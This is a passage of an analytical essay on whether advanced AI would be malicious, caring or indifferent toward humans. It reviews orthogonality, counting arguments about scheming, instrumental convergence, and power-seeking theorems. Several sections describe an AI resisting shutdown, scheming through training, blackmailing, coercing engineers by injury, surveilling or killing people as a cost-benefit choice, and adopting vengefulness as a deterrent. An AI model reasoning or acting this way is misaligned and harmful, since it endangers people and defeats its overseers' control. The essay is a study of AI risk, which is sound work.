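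Frank's theory exposes a weakness in this argument. If everyone knows that an AI, once attacked, will recalculate and find revenge not worthwhile, nobody will believe its threat to retaliate. Human threats are believable because of the inflexibility that Yudkowsky counted as a drawback. He recognized this in the case of friendship, noting that people prefer friends who will not drop them when circumstances change. Bostrom writes that an agent that can rewrite its own goals and let others inspect them might adopt keeping its promises as a terminal goal, so that others will make deals with it. He was writing about deals, but threats would work the same way. A machine that began with no ill will could therefore have a reason to give itself something very like vengefulness. This would still be far from AM's hatred, since it would be aimed at whoever had crossed the machine and would have no effect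 if nobody did.

An AI could also get human motives by copying humans rather than by evolving. Bostrom mentions a detailed computer emulation of a human brain, which might inherit the original person's motives, including hatreds. Language models learn from human writing, a route Yudkowsky partly anticipated in a footnote. He allowed that a fairly stupid AI might pick up the idea of punching back from human literature, though he thought it might equally burst into tears and accuse its attacker of not loving it any more. Elsewhere in the same text, he guaranteed that no AI bent on exterminating humanity would make a speech about how humans had had their day, though language models will now write such a speech on request.

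Given this argument, we can't just assume that a powerful mind with a grievance would naturally come to hate. Anyone who predicts hatred has to name a cause, such as competitive training, imitation of people, or a designer who wanted it. The argument does not show that these causes are absent or too weak to matter, or that a hateful machine is impossible. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any terminal goal, allows for cruel goals as well as goals like counting grains of sand.

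### The blind machine

People who stop picturing an AI as a person may instead make the mistake of reasoning about it as a "mere machine", like a lawn mower. Yudkowsky and Soares call this mechanomorphism in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their main example is Kasparov, who was asked in 1989 whether a computer would ever be world chess champion. "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" he replied, and added that no program would surpass human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination. He lost his match against Deep Blue in 1997. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the mistake stems from how human brains work, because they seem to process animals and objects separately. Some people with brain damage can no longer recognise animals but can still recognise objects, and others have the opposite problem.

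An AI capable of wiping out humanity would be very good at predicting the world, including what its operators meant. Mechanomorphism leads people to imagine instead a machine that does so without ever learning that people wanted something else. Clearer instructions would help if an AI misunderstood people, but not if it understood its instructions and gave them no weight.

Yudkowsky and Soares read *The Matrix* as making both mistakes at once. Its machines are supposed to be cold because they are made of metal, yet they feel a very human disgust at people's illogic and emotion. Yudkowsky and Soares trace both mistakes to the belief that a mind must work like a human one if it works at all. Someone who believes this will either attribute human feelings to a capable AI or, seeing that it has none, conclude that it can't be capable.

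### Is the wish to rule a projection too?

Pinker, who had explained vengeance as a doomsday machine, later accused people who worry about AI takeover of anthropomorphism. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) complains that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argues that despots and serial killers exist because of how natural selection shaped the brains of one species of primate, and that intelligence alone would not produce them. He finds it telling that so few prophets imagine an AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anybody.

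The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun make the biological case at more length in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because intelligence helped our ancestors gain status in violent primate groups, but that it no more creates that drive than horns do. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. To Zador and LeCun, this suggests that the drive to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They say AI systems never went through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct and can serve whatever goals people give them. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad goes further in *Lemoine Syndrome*, treating even the fear that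 an AI will "want" to stay plugged in as a projection of our own evolved selfishness.

Yudkowsky could accept most of this. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something", as Pinker puts it, is a premise of Yudkowsky's own argument. They disagree about what follows. Hatred and love of rank involve wanting something for its own sake, so there is no reason to expect them in a machine unless somebody puts them there. But an agent could seek power because it helps with almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, in Bostrom's example, but people with all sorts of aims do it because not doing it would get in the way. An AI that placed no value on its own existence could try to stay switched on for a similar reason. Elephants and testosterone are good evidence against a machine that enjoys ruling, but not against one that takes control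 because control is useful.

In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, admirers of Pinker's books complain that he has argued about AI for years without showing any familiarity with this idea. The complaint is a little unfair, because in 2015 he considered an AI so good at one task, such as commandeering energy, that it disregarded human safety. He answered that engineers would build in safeguards, as they do with table saws, and would have plenty of time because progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow". His claim about slow progress now looks wrong.

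In a later essay, excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, Pinker calls a machine that pursued paperclips and was oblivious to every other goal "artificially stupid". But he earlier defined intelligence as skill at finding new ways to reach a goal, whatever the goal is. A paperclip maximizer that understood why people objected to being turned into paperclips, and carried on, would not be stupid in that sense. Calling it oblivious likens it to the lawn mower again. Pinker also claims that no technologically sophisticated society would build such a machine and put it in charge, which is harder to dismiss. Whether he is right depends on how reliably developers can give a machine the goals they intend, and on whether they would notice a failure in time.

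## The argument that most possible goals ignore humans

An AI with no reason to hate people might still care about them, so anyone who predicts indifference has to explain why c, the AI's weight on human welfare, would be zero rather than positive. The usual explanation is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and very few of the enormous number of possible goals involve raising or lowering human welfare. Unless something steers an AI towards one of those few, its goal will probably not involve human welfare.

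### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012, Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently. He imagined a graph with intelligence on one axis and final (terminal) goals on the other, and held that more or less every point on it represents a possible agent. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. He allowed a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

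People often object that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see that paperclips are not worth having, or that cruelty is wrong. Bostrom answers by drawing on Hume, who thought that a belief cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Stuart Armstrong's *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics 1*, which defends the thesis, also draws on Hume. But Bostrom did not want the thesis to depend on Hume being right, so he borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about pain he will feel on any day except a Tuesday, and would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Likewise, even if some moral truths move everyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan brilliantly without being able to grasp them.

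*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation between intelligence and goals. It points out that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to keep organisms alive, so what an animal learns depends on what it needs, and it calls the paperclip story "highly unrealistic" for this reason. This is a fair description of animals, and it is some evidence about which minds are likely. But it does not show that a brilliant paperclip maker is impossible, because developers need not repeat what evolution did.

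The thesis is weaker than people often assume. Bostrom said in a footnote that it concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence some particular goal might still be very hard in practice. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains that some possible AIs would make paperclips and others would be nice, and that the thesis is not a prediction about which of them people will build. The possible AIs also include malicious ones like AM. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis as the claim that making an AI very capable does not ensure that it will value human welfare or anything else in particular.

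*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that Armstrong's wording is easy to misread. He apparently meant that high intelligence can be combined with almost any motivation, but readers could take him to mean that it is about equally likely to go with any motivation. Only the second claim would support a forecast about an AI's goals, and neither Hume's account of motivation nor Parfit's example of a man indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays gives any reason to believe it.

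### Counting goals

Yudkowsky's *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* contains the best-known map of possible minds. All human minds fit into one tiny dot. Around the dot is an ellipse of smarter minds that we would still recognise as people, around that is everything those minds might grow into, and the rest of the map holds minds in general. Yudkowsky wrote that two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. People and petunias at least share ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has hardly changed in two billion years. Bostrom makes the same point with the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill. They seem vastly different to us because we compare them only with other humans, but somebody looking at their brains side by side might not be able to tell which was whose.

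Yudkowsky used the map to warn against generalising about minds at all, not to conclude that an AI would be indifferent. Among minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, he reasoned, any claim about what all minds do has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and any claim that some mind does a certain thing has as many chances to be true. This counts equally against "no AI would hate us" and "every AI would be kind". He advised people to ask how a particular mind works and what its makeup causes it to do.

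A toy example shows how counting possible goals is supposed to favour indifference. Each goal consists of one thing from a list of a million, such as paperclips, sea temperature or human welfare, and a direction, either more or less of it. Of the two million possible goals, one is to raise human welfare, one is to lower it, and the other 1,999,998 ignore it. If each goal combined ten things instead of one, it would be about ten times as likely to include human welfare, but the chance would still be only one in 100,000.

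In this example malice is as rare as care, because every goal that favours human welfare has a counterpart that opposes it. Malice comes out less likely than care only if we also assume that developers want the goals that favour human welfare and not their opposites. Bostrom noted that if designers are competent, we can predict an AI's goal from what they wanted it to be. Even clumsy designers should produce care more often than malice, since many of them are aiming for care and hardly any are aiming for malice (leaving aside faults that reverse a goal). So the full argument makes indifference by far the most likely outcome, followed by care and then malice. This is a large part of why researchers have found AM so implausible.

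### Two measures over the same goals

The weak step is going from "few possible goals mention people" to "the AI's goal probably won't mention people". Turning a count into a probability requires a measure, a rule that assigns a probability to each goal. The toy example gave every goal the same chance. The second row instead assumes that an AI picks up goals from human writing, roughly in proportion to how much people write about pursuing them. Its figures are invented, but for a system that learns from text, some measure of this kind is at least as reasonable as a uniform one.

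| Measure | Care | Indifference | Malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal equally likely | 1 in 2,000,000 | 1,999,998 in 2,000,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Goals weighted by human writing | 29% | 70% | 1% |

Both rows describe the same two million goals, so the number of goals cannot tell us which row to believe.

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners touching the edge, and a random straight line joins two points on the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the line is chosen. It is 1/3 if the two endpoints are chosen at random, 1/2 if a point is chosen at random along a radius and the line is drawn through it at a right angle to that radius, and 1/4 if the line's midpoint is chosen at random inside the circle. The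 post argues that questions about a "random" superintelligence likewise have no answer until somebody specifies how it is chosen.

One reader objected that the same problem applies to the choice of measure, because almost any measure not rigged in favour of friendly goals would give them a tiny share. The author replied with an analogy to DNA. Most DNA sequences that could produce a creature as intelligent as a mouse would presumably produce one without legs, perhaps just a blob of brain. Yet legs are common, because natural selection favours them in many circumstances. The author does not think we know how hard it is to set up a training process that similarly favours not killing people.

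One reader put the chance that a randomly chosen superintelligent network would be friendly at one in 10 to the power 9,999. The reader's estimate rose to around 20% for a network that developers had pretrained on human text, and to perhaps 50% after further training. These were, by the reader's own account, the first numbers that came to mind. But if anything like them is right, the chance that an AI will be friendly depends almost entirely on the details of its training, and hardly at all on how many kinds of mind are possible.

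### The parody about addition

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) is the fullest criticism of this kind of reasoning. It responds to a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about schemers, AIs that behave well in training only so that they can pursue some other goal later. The paper criticizes the argument that nearly any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to scheme, while an AI that behaves well sincerely needs a fairly specific goal, so there are in some sense "more" schemers and training should tend to produce one. An indifferent AI need not be a schemer, but the case for expecting indifference counts goals in the same way.

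Belrose and Pope replied with a parody, which argues that training should produce networks that memorise their training problems instead of learning to add. A network that has learned to add must get new problems right, whereas one that has only memorised can give any answer to new ones, so there are far more ways to memorise than to learn. Belrose and Pope worked through the figures for a real network that was trained on 992 problems in adding numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems, each with 19,999 possible answers. Of all the functions that get those 992 right, the share that also gets more than half of the test problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute, yet the network learned to add.

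Networks can fail in the way the parody predicts. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that do, by rewarding them for doing badly on examples outside the training set. These networks got almost every training example right but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. An ordinary training run ended close to networks like these and scored 98.5%. Something about training avoids the bad networks, and we can't learn what it is by counting networks.

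Belrose and Pope think the argument fails because it relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no known reason to favour one. The term is unrelated to indifference to people. Dice seem to support the principle only because people make them to land on each face equally often. It would be wrong to treat every orientation a die can take in the air as an equally likely resting position, since a die almost never comes to rest on a corner.

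They also doubt that an AI has the kind of goal the count requires, one stored in a "slot" where developers could replace it without changing anything else. On their view, an AI learns many habits that depend on context, and its "goal" is a summary of the resulting behaviour. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many surgical plans, has a second program estimate how likely each is to lead to a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system could be described as having the goal of avoiding lawsuits, but giving it more plans to choose from would not lead it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery. It would probably find plans that fool the second program, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the room and never operate. They conclude that the way to predict an AI's goals is to look at the behaviour in its training data.

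They conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1%, which is lower than the parody can justify. If a count is worthless as evidence, discarding it removes support for scheming but is not evidence against it. They do offer some evidence against scheming, including the tendency of networks to prefer functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, but only sketch it briefly.

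Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied in the discussion below the essay that a sensible count gives simpler possibilities more weight. This weighting favors addition, because a simple function corresponds to many more settings of a network's numbers than a complicated one. It doesn't favor helpfulness, because "the goal is helpfulness" takes more specifying than "the goal is" followed by whatever random contents are in memory. Training might not expose a random goal either, because an AI clever enough to scheme would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was. Byrnes conceded that this picture is far beyond simple game-playing agents, and he was not sure that it was a good way to think about today's best language models either.

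Another participant answered that the argument then depends on how the possible goals are weighted, not on how many there are. Someone who flips a coin 1,000 times and gets 600 heads can be confident that its bias is close to 0.6, even though nearly all the possible guesses are wrong. The participant also described an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of fetching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels, the agent learned to fetch it, even though many strange rules would also have fitted those levels. This is encouraging, but the researchers could see the agent's mistake and knew how to correct it, which may not be true of an AI that hides its goal.

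### Developers do not pick minds at random

In 2016, a reader of the exchange between Caplan and Yudkowsky pointed out that a program drawn at random would almost certainly not work at all, let alone be an indifferent superintelligence, and that developers do not design AIs at random anyway. Even the pessimistic version of the argument therefore has to assume that something selects very strongly for capability, which leaves open whether the same process also selects for care for humans. Caplan called "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or group is automatically nice.

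Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) uses aircraft to make the point. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but powered flight is common because engineers were trying to achieve it. The comparison makes AI developers' task look somewhat easier than it is, because an engineer can see whether an aeroplane has left the ground, while a developer who watches an AI behave well may not know why it does so.

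In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training selects for whatever performs well, that many different sets of drives would perform well, and that most of these would lead somewhere terrible once the AI had more power. According to Asterisk's summary, the book also argues that rapid self-improvement would warp whatever values people tried to program in. The argument from training is better than one that treats developers as picking at random from all possible minds, because it considers only the drives that fit the training. But it still relies on counting, since it assumes that the drives people would like have a small share of the probability.

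In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, apply the same reasoning to a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many goals could lead someone to share cookies, and perhaps most of them are not generous, but nobody concludes that the colleague is probably a poisoner. The analogy works well against an argument that only counts possible goals. But it relies heavily on our experience of colleagues, who are human and have eaten cookies with us before, and we have no such experience of superintelligent AIs.

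Barnett and colleagues make a stronger argument about how training works. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which "trained" humans to leave descendants but produced a species that likes ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can act only on genes, which hold far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every number in a network directly. They think this makes training more like upbringing. Upbringing passes on a culture's values fairly reliably, including its hatreds. For example, a child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to charge interest on loans will very probably think so too.

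### Shared concepts and separate goals

Some recent research casts doubt on the map of minds itself. A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence or a picture, into a long list of numbers called a representation, and inputs it treats as similar get similar lists. In 2024, Huh and three colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which networks with different training data and objectives "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality" (quoted in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, 2026). *Representing Beauty* (2025) describes how Jha and colleagues translated between the representations of different networks without any matched examples, which is a little like translating between two languages without a dictionary or any bilingual text.

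John David Pressman, who writes about AI as jdp, takes this as evidence against the petunia comparison. If networks that learn from the same world learn to represent it in similar ways, the AIs people build may fall within a small part of Yudkowsky's range of possible AIs, however large that range is.

Researchers still dispute how far the convergence goes. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no agreement on what the networks are converging to, and reports that better networks look more alike only on one measure of similarity. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent similarity may be chance correlation. Both papers are also cautious about the stronger claim that networks are discovering the true structure of reality, but Pressman's objection requires only that networks learn similar concepts from similar data.

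Even so, Pressman grants that shared concepts do not imply shared goals, and he expects models to describe the world alike but use that description differently. Someone could connect a network that understands the world very well to a program that searches for plans to maximize paperclips. He thinks the first highly capable AIs are unlikely to be like this, but says the space of possible goals is still vast and includes maximizing paperclips.

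Reinforcement learning, the kind of fine-tuning in which developers score a model's own answers, could also move an AI's goals away from the text it learned from. A small quirk that happens to earn a high score can grow. Pressman describes a model whose answers were judged by another language model. The first model occasionally repeated the word "yes", which made the judge more likely to answer "yes" as well, and it could end up producing little else. Pressman accepts that reinforcement learning does not converge the way pretraining does. The OpenAI employee known as roon has likewise written that repeating a training run with only the random seed changed gives a slightly different personality.

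In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that learning from human data makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts, "but this doesn't help much." They compare this to a million monkeys at typewriters trying to produce the works of Shakespeare. If we settled for the first act of *Hamlet* and corrected the typos, the chances would improve astronomically but still be hopeless. They say an AI has to know what "kindness" means to predict text, but that does not make it steer towards kindness in the way people mean it. On another page, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they add that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, because many different drives could produce the same behaviour.

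The monkeys are a poor example because they type at random, and the two sides disagree about whether randomness is the right model. A language model trained on *Hamlet* often enough can reproduce the first act. The distinction between knowing and caring is much harder to answer, because an AI that understands exactly what people value and gives it no weight is a coherent possibility.

In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith, whose report Belrose and Pope had criticised, takes a middle position. He agrees that knowing about something is not the same as caring about it, but thinks that knowing makes caring more likely. Evolution could never have made humans directly motivated by genetic fitness, because our ancestors had no concept of it. A language model, by contrast, acquires concepts such as honesty and harmlessness before developers start to shape its behaviour,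 so its motives can form around them. He also accuses pessimists of inconsistency, because they treat every incident of bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard but do not treat good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easy. Still, he expects the motives of current AIs to look quite strange if anyone understands them properly, and he found some of their recorded reasoning "fairly creepy".

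Carlsmith argues that safety depends most on whether an AI rejects certain actions, such as deceiving its operators or resisting shutdown. In terms of U = G + cW, an AI with c = 0 would be indifferent to how people fare, but it could still leave them unharmed if G included a strong aversion to disobeying them. So even if most possible goals are indifferent to people, it does not follow that the AI kills anyone. Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such aversions in strange minds that are smarter than people.

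### Human data makes hatred likelier too

Human writing contains a great deal about both kindness and cruelty, though critics of the counting argument usually bring it up as good news. Malice requires an AI to have some idea of what is bad for people, which a language model has and almost no mind drawn at random would. In the table above, moving from the first measure to the second makes care 580,000 times more likely and malice 20,000 times more likely. The exact figures mean nothing, since they follow from numbers made up for the example. But both outcomes become more likely because text by people who love and hate each other makes it easy for an AI to have goals about human welfare, whether to promote it or to damage it.

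The same thing happens in the argument over current AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares cite incidents, including an AI that resorted to blackmail and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this is distinctly human, since Hitler was a real person and a real antisemite. If they are right, the incidents are weaker evidence for the paperclip maximizer but hardly evidence against hatred. Barnett and colleagues stress that such behaviour is rare, and experiments can test how readily models take on hostile personas.

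Pressman remembers Yudkowsky dismissing AM because nobody would get close enough to alignment to build an AI that felt anything as human as spite, although Pressman could not find the remark again. He replied by pointing to Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened some of its users in 2023. Sydney's threats do not show that it wanted anything. But the size of the range of possible minds was a reason to think both care and hatred improbable in an AI, so anyone who rejects that reasoning about care because AIs learn from people has to reject it about AM's hatred too.

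## When an indifferent machine acts like an enemy

An AI indifferent to human welfare could still lie to people, disarm them and kill them if that helped it achieve some other goal. To its victims, this may look a lot like malice. The main reason to expect such behavior is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate goals.

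### The chess robot

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that giving an AI a harmless goal does not make the AI harmless. He claimed that advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he used the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. It can't play if it is switched off, so by its own standards that is a very bad outcome, and it will try to prevent it. With more computers it could play more and better, so it will try to break into other machines, copy itself onto them and steal resources. Nothing in its goal gives it a reason to care whom it hurts, and Omohundro compared it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

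Bostrom turned this into a general thesis in his 2012 paper. He listed five things that would help with a wide range of terminal goals: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Even a modest goal can lead an AI to acquire resources. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use extra resources to keep checking the count, never stopping as long as checking used up nothing it valued. He noted that human beings "might constitute potential threats" and certainly constitute physical resources. But he allowed for exceptions. An AI without the technology to gather resources easily might not bother, and one with equally powerful competitors might find that they had already taken everything.

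### Why it might not leave people alone

*But why would the AI kill us?*, by Soares, argues that a completely indifferent AI would still have reasons to kill people. It responds to the common objection that space is enormous and such an AI could simply go elsewhere. One reason is that living things contain usable energy. Soares recalled, without rechecking, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives similar figures, about 10 million joules a day from sunlight and 100 million joules stored in plants and other organisms. Burning all the life on an average patch of land would therefore yield only about ten days' worth of sunlight, and an AI could do it only once. Soares argues that even a small gain is enough, because an AI can both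 mine the asteroids and harvest the Earth, and will do both if it gets more energy from the Earth than it uses in the harvest.

Soares's next reason applies even if the AI wants nothing on Earth. If it surrounded the sun with collectors to capture all its light, the Earth would freeze, and people would die as a side effect, like Hawking's ants. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* estimates that the AI would lose less than a billionth of the sunlight by leaving a gap for the Earth. But an AI with no interest in people has no reason to give up even that. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares under the post that he found it more plausible that very rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate.

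The last reason is that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first even if the people themselves didn't. This gives the AI a motive that concerns people in particular, and it can't satisfy that motive by moving to the asteroid belt. Christiano thought that fighting between AIs was a more likely cause of human extinction than plain indifference. A few days' head start makes little difference to how much a civilisation eventually owns, but it could decide a war, so an AI at war might take whatever it could from people to gain that head start.

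Soares also considers the objection that humans have not killed all the cows. He answers that we keep cows because we can't yet turn their atoms into anything more useful. Horses were useful too, but their numbers collapsed once cars replaced them. Horses are still around largely because some people like them, and an indifferent AI would not have that reason to keep people around.

### The cost of a rival

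Suppose an AI weighs three ways of dealing with the risk that people will build a rival. If it leaves people unwatched, there is a 5% chance that they will build one and the AI will lose 60 units of its goal, which is an expected loss of 3 units. If it watches everyone closely enough to rule this out, it loses 2 units. If it kills everyone, it loses 1 unit when people are easy to kill and 4 when they can fight back.

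| Option | Cost if removal is easy | Cost if removal is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Leave people unwatched | 3 | 3 |
| Watch them | 2 | 2 |
| Remove them | 1 | 4 |
| **What the AI does** | removes them | watches them |

The table doesn't include human welfare, so an AI that kills everyone in one column and tolerates everyone in the other has the same attitude to people in both.

Changing the figures shows how this differs from hatred. If the chance of a rival drops from 5% to 1%, the expected loss from leaving people alone is only 0.6 units, too little for the AI to attack even when people are easy to kill. If people destroyed every computer on which they could build a rival, the AI would no longer have a reason to attack. An AI that hated people strongly enough would still attack, and the loss of those computers might make it easier.

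People could also give the indifferent AI a reason to keep them alive. When removal is easy, watching people takes one unit more than killing them. If people did something for the AI worth more than one unit, such as maintaining its power stations, it would do better to watch them than to kill them. This would last only while those figures held. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an AI trades with people only as long as trade brings in more than taking what they have by force. Bostrom imagined an AI that calculates digits of pi and cooperates with people because cooperation gets it more digits. Once it expects more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour takes "a sinister turn", although its goal has not changed. Years of good treatment from such a machine would be weak evidence of how it would act once it no longer needed anyone.

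An indifferent AI does not seek to cause pain for its own sake. It would choose an agonising way of killing people over a painless one if it took slightly fewer resources, but it would have no reason to prolong the agony.

People disagree about whether the easy or the hard column is more realistic. Soares thinks that taking people apart would be much easier than running a surveillance system that clever people are constantly trying to defeat. Another participant answered that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with what it takes to keep that person alive, and almost nothing compared with everything the AI owned. If so, either option would take only a tiny share of the AI's resources. A perfectly indifferent AI would still choose the option that used less, but even a very slight preference about people could outweigh the difference.

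### When pain is useful

An AI that can kill everyone using one unit has little need to frighten anybody, but a weaker one might. Christiano suggested that an AI in the middle of a takeover could threaten people to make them back down, and carry out some of the threats. Suppose an AI depends on engineers to run its power stations, and they refuse to work. Injuring one of them in front of the others uses 1 unit and secures labour worth 5. The AI injures the engineer even though c, the weight it gives to human welfare, is zero, because the suffering advances its own goal. Hostage-taking works the same way. The AI doesn't care about the hostage's welfare, but it can use the threat of harm to get what it wants from a family or government that does.

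It makes no difference to the engineer that the machine is indifferent. Like a malicious machine, it has to know what hurts people, and it may choose the cruellest treatment available because that persuades the other engineers to go back to work. An observer could sometimes tell the two machines apart. A convincing fake recording of an injury would serve an indifferent AI just as well as a real injury, unless people can check whether the recording is real. An indifferent AI also gains nothing by hurting someone where nobody will ever find out, and it stops once the engineers are back at work, unless it expects more cruelty to keep them there.

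An indifferent machine could make itself vindictive to deter attacks, as human vengefulness does. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with pointing out that an AI could add a desire for retribution to its utility function and then let others see it, which could be useful in threats between AI systems as well as against people. The AI would then want to harm an attacker as an end in itself, so its ill will would be real even though it began as a deterrent.

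### What the theorems prove

These arguments rely on invented examples, and critics such as Pinker suspect their authors of projecting human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the matter mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and a reward function gives each state a number. A policy, or rule for choosing actions, is optimal if no other policy earns more reward. They defined an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the reward it could get from there by acting optimally, averaged over many reward functions.

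A small example shows how the proof works. An agent can let someone switch it off, which leaves it in one state permanently, or it can stay on and settle in one of three other states. The four final states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, in any of 24 possible orders. "Off" has the highest reward in 6 of them, so staying on is optimal in the other 18. Averaged over all the orders, an agent that is off gets 2.5 and one that stays on gets 3.75, so staying on also gives it more power. The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If a reward function makes "off" the best state, swapping the reward for "off" with that of any other state makes staying on optimal. There are three such swaps, so the reward functions that make staying on optimal always outnumber those that make "off" optimal.

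Turner and colleagues proved general versions of this result and applied them to the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a single "game over" state, but a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other states. So most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though most of them are nothing like Pac-Man's usual scoring. The player doesn't need a fear of death or any other human trait to preserve itself.

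This power is much milder than the power to rule, though. The same theorems suggest that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but acknowledged that they did not yet understand formally when power-seeking would disempower anyone else. In saying "most", they also count every rearrangement of the rewards equally. They pointed out that some arrangements are more likely in practice, since designers try to choose good ones. The argument from counting possible goals has the same problem.

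Turner later worked on extending the theory from optimal policies to learned ones, in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). *The Veto Variable* (2026) explains that the later theorems cover a wider class of decision-makers but still describe tendencies across many goals and do not establish anything definite about any one agent. Turner has also argued that trained policies do not optimise reward, which makes it harder to apply theorems about reward to a language model.

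Benson-Tilsen and Soares modelled indifference by dividing a universe into regions, one of which contains people, and giving an AI a utility function that the state of that region does not affect. If the AI can get more resources out of the region than it puts in, and can use them to do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal plan interferes with the region. An AI that cares a little about the people still interferes if it gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose through anything that happened to them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their mathematics is simple, and it does not establish whether a real AI would maximise anything so single-mindedly.

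### Useful to have, not always worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that just because something would be useful to an AI doesn't mean the AI will pursue it. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but most people don't try to become billionaires because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. Similarly, an AI that just wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to invent advanced technology first, because that would delay the milk.

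Gallow then imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Given any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. This holds even if the options are to keep calculating pi or to stop and repurpose humanity's atoms, because Sia might have a desire not to stop. With three or more options, weak biases appear, and Sia is somewhat likelier to choose options that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires or give her more choices later. Gallow finds no such general bias towards survival or acquiring resources, and concludes that the biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. Even the bias towards keeping one's goals is in dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals, and *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental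 Convergence* questions whether philosophers' existing accounts of what it means to "promote" a goal can support the dangerous conclusions.

Gallow reaches different results from Benson-Tilsen and Soares mainly because their models allow different kinds of desire. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the AI values only how things end up. Gallow's agent, Sia, can also have desires about how things come about, and for every random desire that favours seizing resources, there is an equally likely one against it. Neither assumption describes an AI that anybody has trained. Developers mostly reward AIs for getting results, which probably makes a goal like "finish the calculation" more common than a goal like "never take a break from calculating". Resources would usually help with the first kind of goal. But the theorems do not establish which goals training makes more common.

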